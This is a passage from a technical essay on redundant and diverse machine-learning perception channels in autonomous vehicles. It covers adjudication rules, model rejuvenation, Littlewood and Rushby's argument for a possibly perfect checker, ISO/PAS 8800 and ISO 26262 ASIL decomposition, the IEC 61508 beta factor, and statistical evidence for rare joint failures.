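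An adjudicator that compares measurements needs a tolerance, and its result can then depend on which pair of channels it compares. Suppose three channels measure distances of 20, 21.5 and 23 metres, and the adjudicator accepts differences of up to 2 metres. The middle value agrees with both of the others, but the outer two differ by 3 metres. Comparing decisions instead of measurements can turn a tiny difference into a contradiction. If the car brakes for anything closer than 20 metres, channels that measure 19.9 and 20.1 metres give opposite instructions. The adjudicator should therefore combine the distances before applying the braking threshold.

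### Two channels and no tie-breaker

When two channels contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone is not enough to identify which. The golf cart had this problem with distances, which it measured with both a lidar and a stereo camera that compared images from two viewpoints. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the cart could not use a majority vote without a third channel. Its designers therefore gave priority to the lidar's distance and used the stereo camera's to check it, as long as the object-detection network had found a vehicle.

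This arrangement weakens the benefit of diversity, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If the lidar is wrong and the camera is right, the cart follows the wrong distance unless it stops when the two disagree. How much this matters depends on how often the lidar fails when the camera does not, and engineers can learn that only by recording both channels' failures together.

The check was also least dependable at close range, where it mattered most, because the camera's distance estimates varied widely there. In some tests an object stayed at a fixed, safe distance, but the cart braked because the system classified the object as too close in some frames. The lidar also served as a safety monitor that could override the cart's other controls if something came too near. According to its log, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, and Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet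 found out why.

To prevent spurious stops, they propose that the cart react only after several consecutive braking signals. This filters out isolated errors but delays every real stop. With ten signals a second, waiting for the third adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres. If detection is intermittent, the count may restart and the delay may be much longer.

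Channels with different jobs can also check each other. On the cart, the distance sensors should return a plausible distance when the network detects an object, and none when it doesn't. If the lidar measures 8 metres but the network detects nothing, the network may have missed somebody or the lidar may have picked up noise. The adjudicator still needs a rule for such cases, and the cautious rule is to treat the measurement as an obstacle.

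### What the car does after a disagreement

Unanimity is a natural rule for a nuclear reactor's instruments only if disagreement leads to a shutdown, because a shut-down reactor is in a safe state. The nearest equivalent for a car is to stop, which is reasonable in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, on a level crossing or in a tunnel. Littlewood and Rushby point out that monitors in general turn a wrong output into a missing one, and that losing a function can itself be dangerous, so some larger system has to take over when a monitor raises an alarm.

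Where stopping is dangerous, the car needs a degraded mode. It might slow down, leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, treat any object detected by either channel as real, and look for a place to pull over. It must still perceive the road to do this, so the system should not discard every detection when the channels disagree about one object.

Wen and colleagues' experiments with the simulated car show what can happen without such a mode. When the car's object detectors did not agree, the adjudicator produced no output, and the car kept its speed and steering. With two detectors, one of which had deliberately corrupted weights, the car hit the vehicle in front in six or seven of ten runs, depending on the models. With only a corrupted detector, it did so in nine of ten. Adding a healthy detector made it possible to notice the fault, but the car had no safe response to it. With three detectors,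 one of them corrupted, the two healthy ones outvoted the corrupted one, and the car did not collide in any of 20 runs.

### Restoring models that may have been compromised

Outvoting a corrupted model works only while most of the models are healthy. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues add rejuvenation, which periodically reloads one of the models from a protected copy, whether or not anybody has noticed a fault. Reloading restores the healthy majority by repairing damage from memory errors or from an attacker who has altered the model.

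They trained three networks on photographs of German traffic signs and then corrupted the weights, which reduced their accuracies from 92–96% to 75–77%. They put these results into a mathematical model in which a network becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds on average and stops working after another 1,523. In the version with rejuvenation, the system reloads one network every 300 seconds. The model gives these probabilities that the system does not produce a wrong output:

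| Number of networks | Without rejuvenation | With rejuvenation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

A single network with rejuvenation did better than three without it, so for this kind of fault, repair can help more than adding versions. The advantage of two networks over three is less convincing. When two networks disagree, the system gives no answer, and the advantage comes from the model not counting that as an error. At the average error rate and overlap that Wen and colleagues measured, two healthy networks would both be wrong on about 2.8% of signs and would give conflicting answers on about 7.0%. Both would be right on only 90.2%, compared with 93.7% for an average healthy network alone. Skipping an answer may be harmless if the car can read the same sign again a moment later, but in the team's earlier driving simulation, skipping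 answers led to collisions.

The researchers also tested rejuvenation in the simulator, with three detectors on eight routes. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, and a detector became compromised after eight seconds on average. Without rejuvenation, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs. When the system reloaded a detector every three seconds, the car did not collide in any run. On one route they also tried longer intervals, and the car collided in one of five runs at five seconds, two of five at seven seconds and three of five at nine seconds.

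Forty runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of about 7%. The simulated mechanism also chose a compromised detector two times out of three, which a real system could do only if it had a way to tell which detector was compromised. More importantly, reloading a model only restores its original weights, so it cannot fix gaps in the training data.

### Models that decline to answer

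A system can also withhold an answer when a model seems likely to be wrong, even if no other model contradicts it. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center arranged three small classifiers in sequence. Each has a meta-classifier, a separate network that estimates whether the classifier will be right about a given image. If the first meta-classifier's score is above 0.9, the system uses the first classifier's answer. Otherwise the image goes to the second classifier, which was trained on images that the first meta-classifier rejected, and then, if necessary, to the third. If all three meta-classifiers reject the image, the system declines to answer.

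They tested the system on 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone, always answering | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First classifier with its meta-classifier | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| All three with rejection | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| All three, always answering | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from letting the first classifier decline to answer. The other two classifiers then answered 1,739 of the images it had declined, 1,436 correctly and 303 incorrectly, which made the system more useful but added undetected errors. Of the 3,533 images that the complete system rejected, the first classifier alone would have classified 937 correctly and the rest, nearly three-quarters, incorrectly.

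The classifiers were also weak. On the same test images, the least complex of Wen and colleagues' three networks classified every image and got 7.0% wrong. The Barcelona system made more errors, even though it declined to classify more than a quarter of the images. Aldomà and colleagues say that their method also works with more accurate models, but a fair test would compare it with a single good network that is also allowed to decline. The meta-classifiers add another source of shared failure because they learn from the same images as the classifiers. If a classifier misidentifies an unfamiliar kind of sign, its meta-classifier can still be confident in the wrong answer.

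A related design sends each input to a specialist. Bloomfield and colleagues tried this with a radio-controlled car, using one network to tell straights from corners and a separate steering network for each. In initial tests, the car steered considerably better than with a single network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Adding specialists does not add redundancy, because no other channel corrects a wrong choice.

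Frequent rejection is a drawback, and Doran and Reif's experiments with handwritten digits help to measure it. Replacing one of the two similar networks described earlier with a less accurate network of a different type reduced identical wrong answers from 0.24% to 0.17% of images but raised disagreements from 0.30% to 1.52%. Per 10,000 images, the more diverse pair would make seven fewer undetected errors but reject 122 more images.

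In the pedestrian example, with independent false alarms, the two channels disagree on about 2% of the ten-second empty stretches, or about once every eight minutes. A car that stopped each time would be useless and probably cause accidents. A driver asked to resolve each disagreement might soon start ignoring the warnings. Before choosing a rule that relies on rejection, engineers should therefore estimate how many disagreements it will produce per hour and test how the car responds to them.

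### A learned driver and a conventional checker

Some production cars now combine a learned driving system with a conventional one. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, for example, uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, which has two parts. In the end-to-end part, learned models turn sensor data into a driving plan. The other part is what NVIDIA calls a safety-certified stack, with separate software for perception and planning. In the CLA, DRIVE AV operates at what NVIDIA calls Level 2++, so a human driver still has to supervise it.

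According to NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA system, the end-to-end part does the core driving, while the conventional part runs alongside it to add redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA said in a later post that this redundancy extends to sensing, planning and execution. In a diagram in its product brief, NVIDIA labels one output a "Validated E2E Plan", which suggests that the conventional part checks the end-to-end part's plan before the car follows it.

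The protection this design provides depends on how the two parts resolve disagreements and whether they make the same mistakes. NVIDIA does not specify on its product page which part prevails when they disagree, or how often they do. If the conventional part may only reject plans, it also needs a safe plan of its own to replace a rejected one. Conventional driving software usually also relies on neural networks to detect objects, even when its planning rules are handwritten. In June 2026 NVIDIA described a layer of rule-based functions meant to keep learned driving models within defined limits. The layer includes perception of the surroundings and automatic emergency braking. If both parts miss the same pedestrian, the conventional part will approve a plan that would hit that pedestrian.

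### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby analyse a checker for which engineers can make a stronger claim. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which either of two systems can shut down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system does much less and uses wiring instead of software, so it is simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

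They call a channel perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. If either channel can make the system safe, the system fails only if both fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The calculation then makes the most pessimistic assumption about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. This gives

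P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Suppose the complex channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and there is a 10% probability that the simple channel is imperfect. In a million encounters, the complex channel fails about 1,000 times. There is a 90% probability that the simple channel covers all of these failures; otherwise, it may cover none. The expected number of system failures is therefore at most 100, so the probability of failure per encounter is at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.

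This calculation includes no error correlation. For two ordinary channels, engineers need to know how many of A's failures B shares, but this calculation assumes that an imperfect B shares them all. The remaining uncertainty is whether B has any fault, which does not change from one encounter to the next. A foggy night makes A more likely to fail without making B more likely to have been badly designed. Multiplying p_A and p_B is therefore valid once both are known.

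The result is an average over the engineers' uncertainty, and an actual fleet need not have that failure rate. If every car has the same simple channel, either the channel is perfect and no car fails, or it is imperfect and the cars may fail as often as they would without it. The 10⁻⁴ is a reasonable basis for deciding beforehand whether to accept the design, but it does not limit the harm if the channel turns out to be imperfect.

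Engineers also have to estimate p_A and p_B, and their doubts about one may affect the other. If the complex channel fails in a test because somebody misunderstood the requirements, the simple channel may rest on the same misunderstanding. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also treat this as a problem that the product formula leaves open. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term C, the probability of a problem that defeats both channels:

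P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

For a well-designed system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce p_A × p_B to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no probability lower than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby also report an alternative from Littlewood and Povyakalo that avoids C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸, however the two beliefs are related.

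Estimating p_B is the least familiar part. Evidence for perfection can include a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software with this kind of evidence, but they admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the approach to systems that must also respond on time.

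A learned checker generally cannot benefit from this argument. If a pedestrian-detection network has missed even one person in testing, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is the failure rate of the other channel. Littlewood and Rushby are equally strict about conventional software, where a single failure during the final assessment invalidates the claim of perfection and the developers must replace the channel. The learned checker may still prevent many accidents, but calculating how many requires its joint failure rate with the primary channel, which again depends on how correlated their failures are.

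Proving the checker's rules correct is not enough to avoid this. Engineers might prove that a checker always brakes when an object on its list is too close, but if a network produces the list, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian the network has missed. The claim of perfection has to cover the whole channel, from the sensor to the brakes. It also has to be about safety rather than one component's specification, since software can meet its specification while the vehicle does something dangerous.

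A simpler checker might brake whenever the lidar detects anything solid within the car's stopping distance, without trying to recognise it. Engineers could examine that logic completely, but the sensor can still miss objects in fog or people in dark clothing, so they could claim perfection only for stated conditions, such as objects above a certain size and reflectivity in clear air. Then p_A would have to be the complex channel's failure rate in those conditions, and the car would need other protection in all other conditions. The checker would also brake for blowing plastic bags and clouds of exhaust. Making it ignore these would require more complicated software, for which perfection is harder to claim.

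## What ISO/PAS 8800 and related standards say about redundancy

Car makers normally have to convince assessors and customers that they have followed the industry's safety standards. The most specific one for learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can approve with less consensus than a full International Standard needs.

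### Faults and insufficient performance

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire, a programming error or a failed camera processor. ISO 21448 deals with functions that perform inadequately without a fault, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI, and it also covers some uses outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that tunes an engine. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, but it notes that systems with complex sensors, which include pedestrian detectors, need all three standards.

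Redundancy against faults differs from redundancy against insufficient performance. Traditional redundant computers run the same calculation two or three times and treat any difference in the output as a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* points out that this is too strict for object detection, where slightly different outputs can all be correct, and argues for comparing what the outputs mean. This comparison can reveal a hardware fault that affects one run, but not a performance gap that every copy of the network shares.

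ISO members voted on the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 until 16 October 2024, and ISO published the document that December. By June 2026 ISO listed it as due for revision. ISO is now preparing a series of full International Standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for the first two parts, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 leaves detailed requirements for machine learning to later parts. Work also began in June 2026 on two technical reports, one on automotive use cases and another called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Measures of dependence between models would fit naturally in the second report.

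### Where redundancy appears in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 10 covers the choice of architectural measures (how components are arranged) and development measures (how engineers build and train them). It includes a section of examples, and the 15-page Annex G contains more. The table of contents in the August 2024 ISO draft lists a section of about three pages in Annex G, G.1.2, titled "Measures for architectural redundancy".

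The free preview of the published edition gives only the title of Annex G, so it does not confirm that this entry was kept. The preview does say that the document adapts "architectural redundancy patterns" from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an earlier report on AI and functional safety. The text of clause 10 and Annex G is available only in the full document, which costs 227 Swiss francs. The public material therefore does not show which redundant designs the document describes, or whether it warns that their failures may be dependent.

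The best public account of the requirements comes from a member of the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO subcommittee. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of them while working through an example. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends redundancy. Together with the contents lists, these sources give the following picture:

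| Status | Content |
|---|---|
| Required | Sufficient architectural or development measures, or both, and an argument that the chosen combination is effective |
| Recommended | Redundancy, along with robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered or artificial examples) |
| Example | The measures in section 10.5 and Annex G |

None of the requirements Hawkins restates mentions redundancy or diversity, although his list is incomplete. Annex G is "informative", which in ISO's terminology means it contains no requirements. On this evidence, a developer could comply using a single well-tested network if the argument for it is convincing. A developer who uses three networks would also need a convincing argument, because using more networks is not enough by itself.

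ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument (here called a safety argument) for each project. ISO explains in the introduction that it did not consider it possible to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) reports that the document defines an AI system as any "item or element that utilises one or more AI models". Engineers could therefore treat the camera and lidar networks as two AI systems or, together with the adjudicator, as one. If they treat them as two, they must make sure someone is responsible for the failures both networks share.

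### Targets and evidence

Clause 8, on assurance arguments, has sections on categories of evidence, on evaluating the argument, and on "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments". The headings show that ISO expects an argument to deal with both numbers and reasoning, but not how much weight to give each. Clause 9 covers the AI safety requirements that the evidence must support. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive these requirements from sources including the safety requirements already given to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found during operation.

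Hawkins shows how this derivation works for a network that finds stop signs. It starts with how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and how many it will encounter. From these figures, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, Hawkins derives a requirement that the network detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections, and a third limits the error in each sign's estimated position to 1.2 metres. Hawkins then combines the three into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90.

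Turning a requirement on signs into a requirement on frames depends on how failures in successive frames are related. If they were independent, a network that missed 5% of frames would miss the same sign ten times in a row for about one sign in ten trillion. But if the 95% requirement is an average over all signs, a network could also meet it by missing the same 5% of signs in every frame. Separate scores for two such networks also don't show how often both miss the same sign, so a redundant system needs another requirement that limits joint failures.

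Neither the headings in the public contents lists of ISO/PAS 8800 nor the requirements in Hawkins's account mention diversity or dependence between models. One of those requirements is that if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, its developers must report this to the people responsible for the larger system. This is the most useful requirement for finding shared weaknesses, because engineers could compare the reports for the camera and the lidar and look for conditions that appear in both. In Hawkins's example, the chosen network met its target only up to a certain level of artificial haze. If the lidar's report also lists fog, adding the lidar does not solve the problem.

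Such a comparison identifies shared conditions but does not show how often both channels fail in them. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and sign damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The example uses about 52,000 images, an average of 30 per combination, before dividing them among 43 kinds of sign. Some combinations may be impossible, and Hawkins adds artificial images where real ones are scarce. Even so, 30 images without a joint failure would only support an upper limit of about 10% on the joint failure rate.

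The example also contains a possible common cause of failure. To save time and money, the developers start from the weights of a network that another company or team trained for an autonomous truck. This is reasonable for a single network, but if a second channel also started from those weights, both could inherit the same weaknesses. Hawkins has the developers record their choices and the reasons for them. This would help a reviewer notice the shared starting point, but only if the reviewer compares the records of both channels.

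*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 more broadly for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves under certain conditions but can ask a person to take over. The problem is harder with two channels, because dividing the vehicle's target between the camera and the lidar requires an assumption about how often they fail together.

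### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 gives developers a strong reason to claim independence. It assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with the strictest development and testing at D. ASIL decomposition lets two redundant elements share a requirement and meet it at lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the following splits:

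| Original level | Permitted split |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) |

The letter in brackets records the original level. For example, if the requirement to detect pedestrians in time has level D, engineers could assign it to the camera and lidar channels at level B(D) each, so neither channel would need the full rigour of level D. The paper gives three reasons for doing this: an element may be too complex to meet a high level, meeting it may cost too much, or the element may not have been developed under ISO 26262. All three can apply to a neural network.

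*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone and that the elements must be sufficiently independent. The first condition rules out a design that brakes only when both a camera and a lidar detect a pedestrian, because neither sensor can prevent the collision by itself.

However, if either channel can trigger the brakes, the decomposition does not work for the requirement that the car must not brake without reason. A false alarm from either channel would violate that requirement, so the channels are not redundant for it. If this requirement has level C, both channels must meet level C for it, even though each needs to meet only level B(D) for the pedestrian requirement.

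If A, B, C and D count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two levels in a permitted split always add up to the original. Adding levels resembles multiplying the failure rates of independent channels. Suppose, for illustration, that each level lowers the failure rate tenfold and that a level B channel fails once in 100 encounters. Two independent level B channels would then fail together once in 10,000 encounters, which corresponds to level D. With an error correlation of 0.1, they would fail together about once in 900 encounters, which is close to level C. With a correlation of 0.6, they would fail together about once in 166, barely better than one channel. ISO 26262 does not attach failure rates like these to software, and an ASIL describes how carefully engineers must develop it. But the comparison shows how much the permission to use lower levels depends on independence.

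Engineers must therefore support the claim with an analysis of dependent failures. The analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes the other fail. Engineers look for links between the elements, such as a shared power supply, shared information, the same environment or the same development mistake. For each link, they must either show that it cannot make both elements fail or add a measure that prevents this. ISO 26262 also states that duplicating the same software does not in general justify lower levels.

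This analysis is largely qualitative and suits links that appear in a design diagram. Two networks can have separate processors, power supplies and source code but have learned from the same labels. The analysis should cover those labels as a shared development influence, but an engineer who works only from the diagram will not find them. The analysis also doesn't measure error correlation, so an engineer can identify every shared cause and still not know how many failures the networks have in common.

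*A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends decomposing requirements as early as possible, preferably in the functional safety concept, the first plan of how the vehicle will meet its safety goals. The networks may not exist at that stage. If later tests show that they often fail together, the developer may have to raise the integrity level of both channels or redesign the system, after committing much of the budget to the lower levels.

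ISO 26262 was also designed mainly for functions that can safely switch off when they detect a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that automated vehicles must keep operating after a fault. Two channels at level B(D) that shut down whenever they disagree would therefore not be enough for a car on a motorway.

ISO 26262 also encourages redundancy outside decomposition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces a table of error-handling methods from the standard's first edition. The table rates "independent parallel redundancy" as recommended at level C and highly recommended at level D, but makes no recommendation for or against it at level B. The method assumes independence, so recommending it does not help anyone show that independence.

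### Can two networks be sufficiently independent?

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can meet the condition of sufficient independence. Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, are the most optimistic. They propose a network that encodes each kind of sensor's measurements with a separate encoder, then combines the resulting features. They say that the independence of the encoders "structurally parallels" the ISO 26262 requirement for freedom from common cause failures, and they compare combining the features to voting between redundant computers.

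The parallel is limited because this is still early fusion, so the encoders are not channels that could each detect a pedestrian alone. Separate encoders can stop glare in the camera image from corrupting the lidar's features, but they can still learn the same gap in the training data. A developer could not use their separation to justify a split into two B(D) elements without evidence about how the encoders' failures affect the output.

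In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied obstacle detection for freight trains that run without staff on board. They concluded from the available performance data that a single machine-learning channel cannot reach safety integrity level 3, the second highest of the four levels used in rail. They therefore propose two channels, one of which uses conventional image processing without AI. If both channels detect an obstacle and their distance estimates agree, the system uses the shorter one. They also require engineers to verify the channels' independence with a statistical test.

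A conventional second channel removes shared training data as a common cause of failure, which is a substantial advantage over using two networks. It may still miss the same obstacles as the network in fog or darkness, particularly if both channels use cameras. The statistical test is a good requirement, but passing it can be weak evidence of independence. Suppose two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters and their failures have a correlation of 0.01, which makes joint failures eleven times as frequent as independence predicts. In a test of 10,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that no joint failure will occur and the channels will pass. A developer should therefore state how much dependence the test could have detected.

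Gottschalk and colleagues are the most sceptical, because they measured high error correlations in the experiments described earlier. Those experiments show that developers cannot simply assume that networks' errors are independent, although the results may not hold for every pair of networks.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "sufficiently". Statistical independence would require zero correlation, which ISO 26262 does not demand. If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters and their misses have a correlation of 0.01, they are independent enough for a limit of one joint failure in 50,000 encounters but not for one in a million. Two networks could therefore qualify in principle, but the optimists have not provided a count of joint failures for a particular pair, with a limit that the count supports.

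### ISO/IEC TR 5469, TS 22440 and UL 4600

The redundancy patterns in ISO/PAS 8800 come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), which applies to all industries. TR 5469 devotes about one page to "Redundancy, ensemble concepts and diversity", next to sections on switching to a backup and on keeping an AI system within safe limits. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

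TR 5469 also classifies AI by how a system uses it. Usage level A1 covers AI that makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system, and A2 covers AI that performs tasks such as diagnosis in such a system. Level C includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A learned second channel may belong to level C if the car is safe enough without it. But if the safety argument relies on that channel to catch the first one's failures, its own failure is critical, and the developer can't treat it as optional.

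The same committees are developing a more demanding successor to TR 5469, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements that cover architectures, among other subjects, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is for guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples of application, and the comment period on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Any requirements for redundant AI in Part 1 could go further than the examples in TR 5469, but the public descriptions do not mention independence between models.

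UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, puts more weight on the safety argument as a whole. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, the standard names problems of neural networks, such as their vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A claim that two networks fail independently would need such justification too. A reviewer could therefore reject the claim if it were unsupported, but the developer still has to find the evidence.

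### The beta factor in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, offers a number for common causes. It was written for industrial equipment such as the sensors and valves of a chemical plant. If one channel fails at a rate λ, the standard's beta-factor method assumes that a fixed share of these failures, β, also affects the other channel:

λ_common = βλ.

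For two equally reliable channels that each fail on a demand with probability p, this gives

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers the remaining failures, which the method treats as independent. When failures are rare, β has almost the same effect as the error correlation ρ. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the channels fail together about 101 times in a million demands, the same as with ρ = 0.1.

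Engineers obtain β from a checklist, scoring factors such as how well the design separates the channels, how different the equipment is, and how well staff understand common causes of failure. A better score gives a lower β, and the values for a pair of channels range from 0.5% to 10%. The method is attractive because it doesn't require years of data on joint failures and is more cautious than assuming independence.

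The β values in IEC 61508 are meant for random hardware failures, so they don't apply to learned models. The checklist gives credit for separate cables and different electronics, but it has no questions about training images, labels or pretrained backbones. Two networks could share all three and still earn a good score and a low β. If each network missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, similar to those measured in small image classifiers, they would miss the same 600 pedestrians in a million. Even the highest β in the checklist would give a prediction of only 101.

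A fixed β also describes input-dependent failures poorly. In the earlier example with day and night images, the two networks shared 60% of one network's failures. If the car drove only by day, that share would fall to about 0.1% with no change to either network. Improving the networks can also raise β. If retraining removes only the failures that one network does not share with the other, β for that network rises to 1 because all its remaining failures are shared, even though the car is no less safe.

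Engineers can still use the formula if they replace the checklist value of β with a measured one. For learned channels, β is the conditional failure rate from the joint failure record, measured in the conditions where the car will drive. Showing that β is low requires the large amount of testing calculated earlier.

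## Assembling and reviewing the safety argument

A safety argument needs an exact claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top-level claim identify the system and model versions, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The two-channel car brakes if either its camera channel or its lidar channel reports a pedestrian. Its developer might want to claim that, on the streets of one named city at up to 50 kilometres an hour, particular versions of the two channels' software will both miss a pedestrian in at most one in a million encounters. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and the developer has recorded 300,000 independent encounters in which the two channels never missed the same pedestrian.

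*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides outlines for several parts of such an argument, including monitors, learned sensors and future changes.

### The premises for this car

Engineers can test whether each channel works alone by disconnecting the other and driving the car towards dummies on a test track. They should also trace the data to confirm that neither channel uses the other's detections. The main doubt is that a channel may work well on average but fail to detect some people. If the lidar gets almost no reflection from a dark coat at 40 metres, the car has only its camera to detect people in dark coats at that distance, and the argument from redundancy does not cover them.

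The bound on each channel's failure rate comes from the 300,000 encounters. If a channel misses 300 pedestrians, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1.1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This figure can be too low if the engineers score the encounters wrongly. When the lidar detects somebody and the car brakes, the camera gets extra time to detect the same person, so its miss rate may look lower than it would be if the camera worked alone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention, so engineers have to reconstruct it from data recorded beforehand. For the camera, they should ask whether it detected the person early enough for a car that had not already slowed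 down.

The safety argument also needs a failure rate for the adjudicator. In about two of every 1,000 encounters, one channel misses a pedestrian whom the other detects, so the record contains about 600 such cases. Even if the adjudicator ordered the car to brake in all 600, its failure rate in these cases could still be as high as 0.5%. That would mean up to ten missed pedestrians per million encounters, ten times the target for the whole system. Engineers can get stronger evidence by deleting one channel's detections from 100,000 recorded encounters and checking that the adjudicator still orders the car to brake every time. They should also test detections that flicker or arrive late, because real misses are often less clear-cut than deleted detections. The greater worry is that somebody will later filter out brief single-channel detections to reduce false alarms, and so remove the only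 detection of a real pedestrian.

The argument also assumes that the car stays within tested conditions. Evidence for this includes automatic checks on location, speed and weather, rules for approving software changes, and a continuing record of each channel's misses. These precautions work best against changes the developer expects, so a new type of electric scooter or a slowly clouding lidar cover may go unnoticed. If single-channel misses become more common in service, the developer should treat the test results as out of date, even if the channels have never failed together.

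The remaining premise is that coincident failures are rare enough, and most of the difficulty lies there.

### What 300,000 clean encounters support

Multiplying the two miss rates gives one joint miss per million encounters, which is the developer's target, but the test record does not show that the car meets it. By the 3/N rule, 300,000 encounters without a joint miss support an upper limit of ten per million at 95% confidence. An error correlation of 0.009 is enough to raise the joint miss rate to that limit. Even if the true rate were five per million, which is above the target, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no joint misses in 300,000 encounters.

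The argument for the remaining factor of ten is that the channels differ. The sensors work on different physical principles, and the developer may also have used separate training data, labels and teams. These differences are reasons to expect fewer shared misses, but none of them establishes how many fewer.

The 600 single-channel misses provide a partial check. Suppose that 3,000 of the encounters took place at night in rain, and that these included 40 of the camera's 300 misses and 30 of the lidar's. If the channels fail independently within night rain, and also within all the other conditions taken together, the expected number of joint misses is

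(40 × 30)/3,000 + (260 × 270)/297,000 ≈ 0.64

in 300,000 encounters, or about 2.1 per million. This is already twice the target, although no joint miss has occurred. Dividing the encounters further, for example by clothing or distance, could raise or lower the estimate.

### One joint miss, and three in the rain

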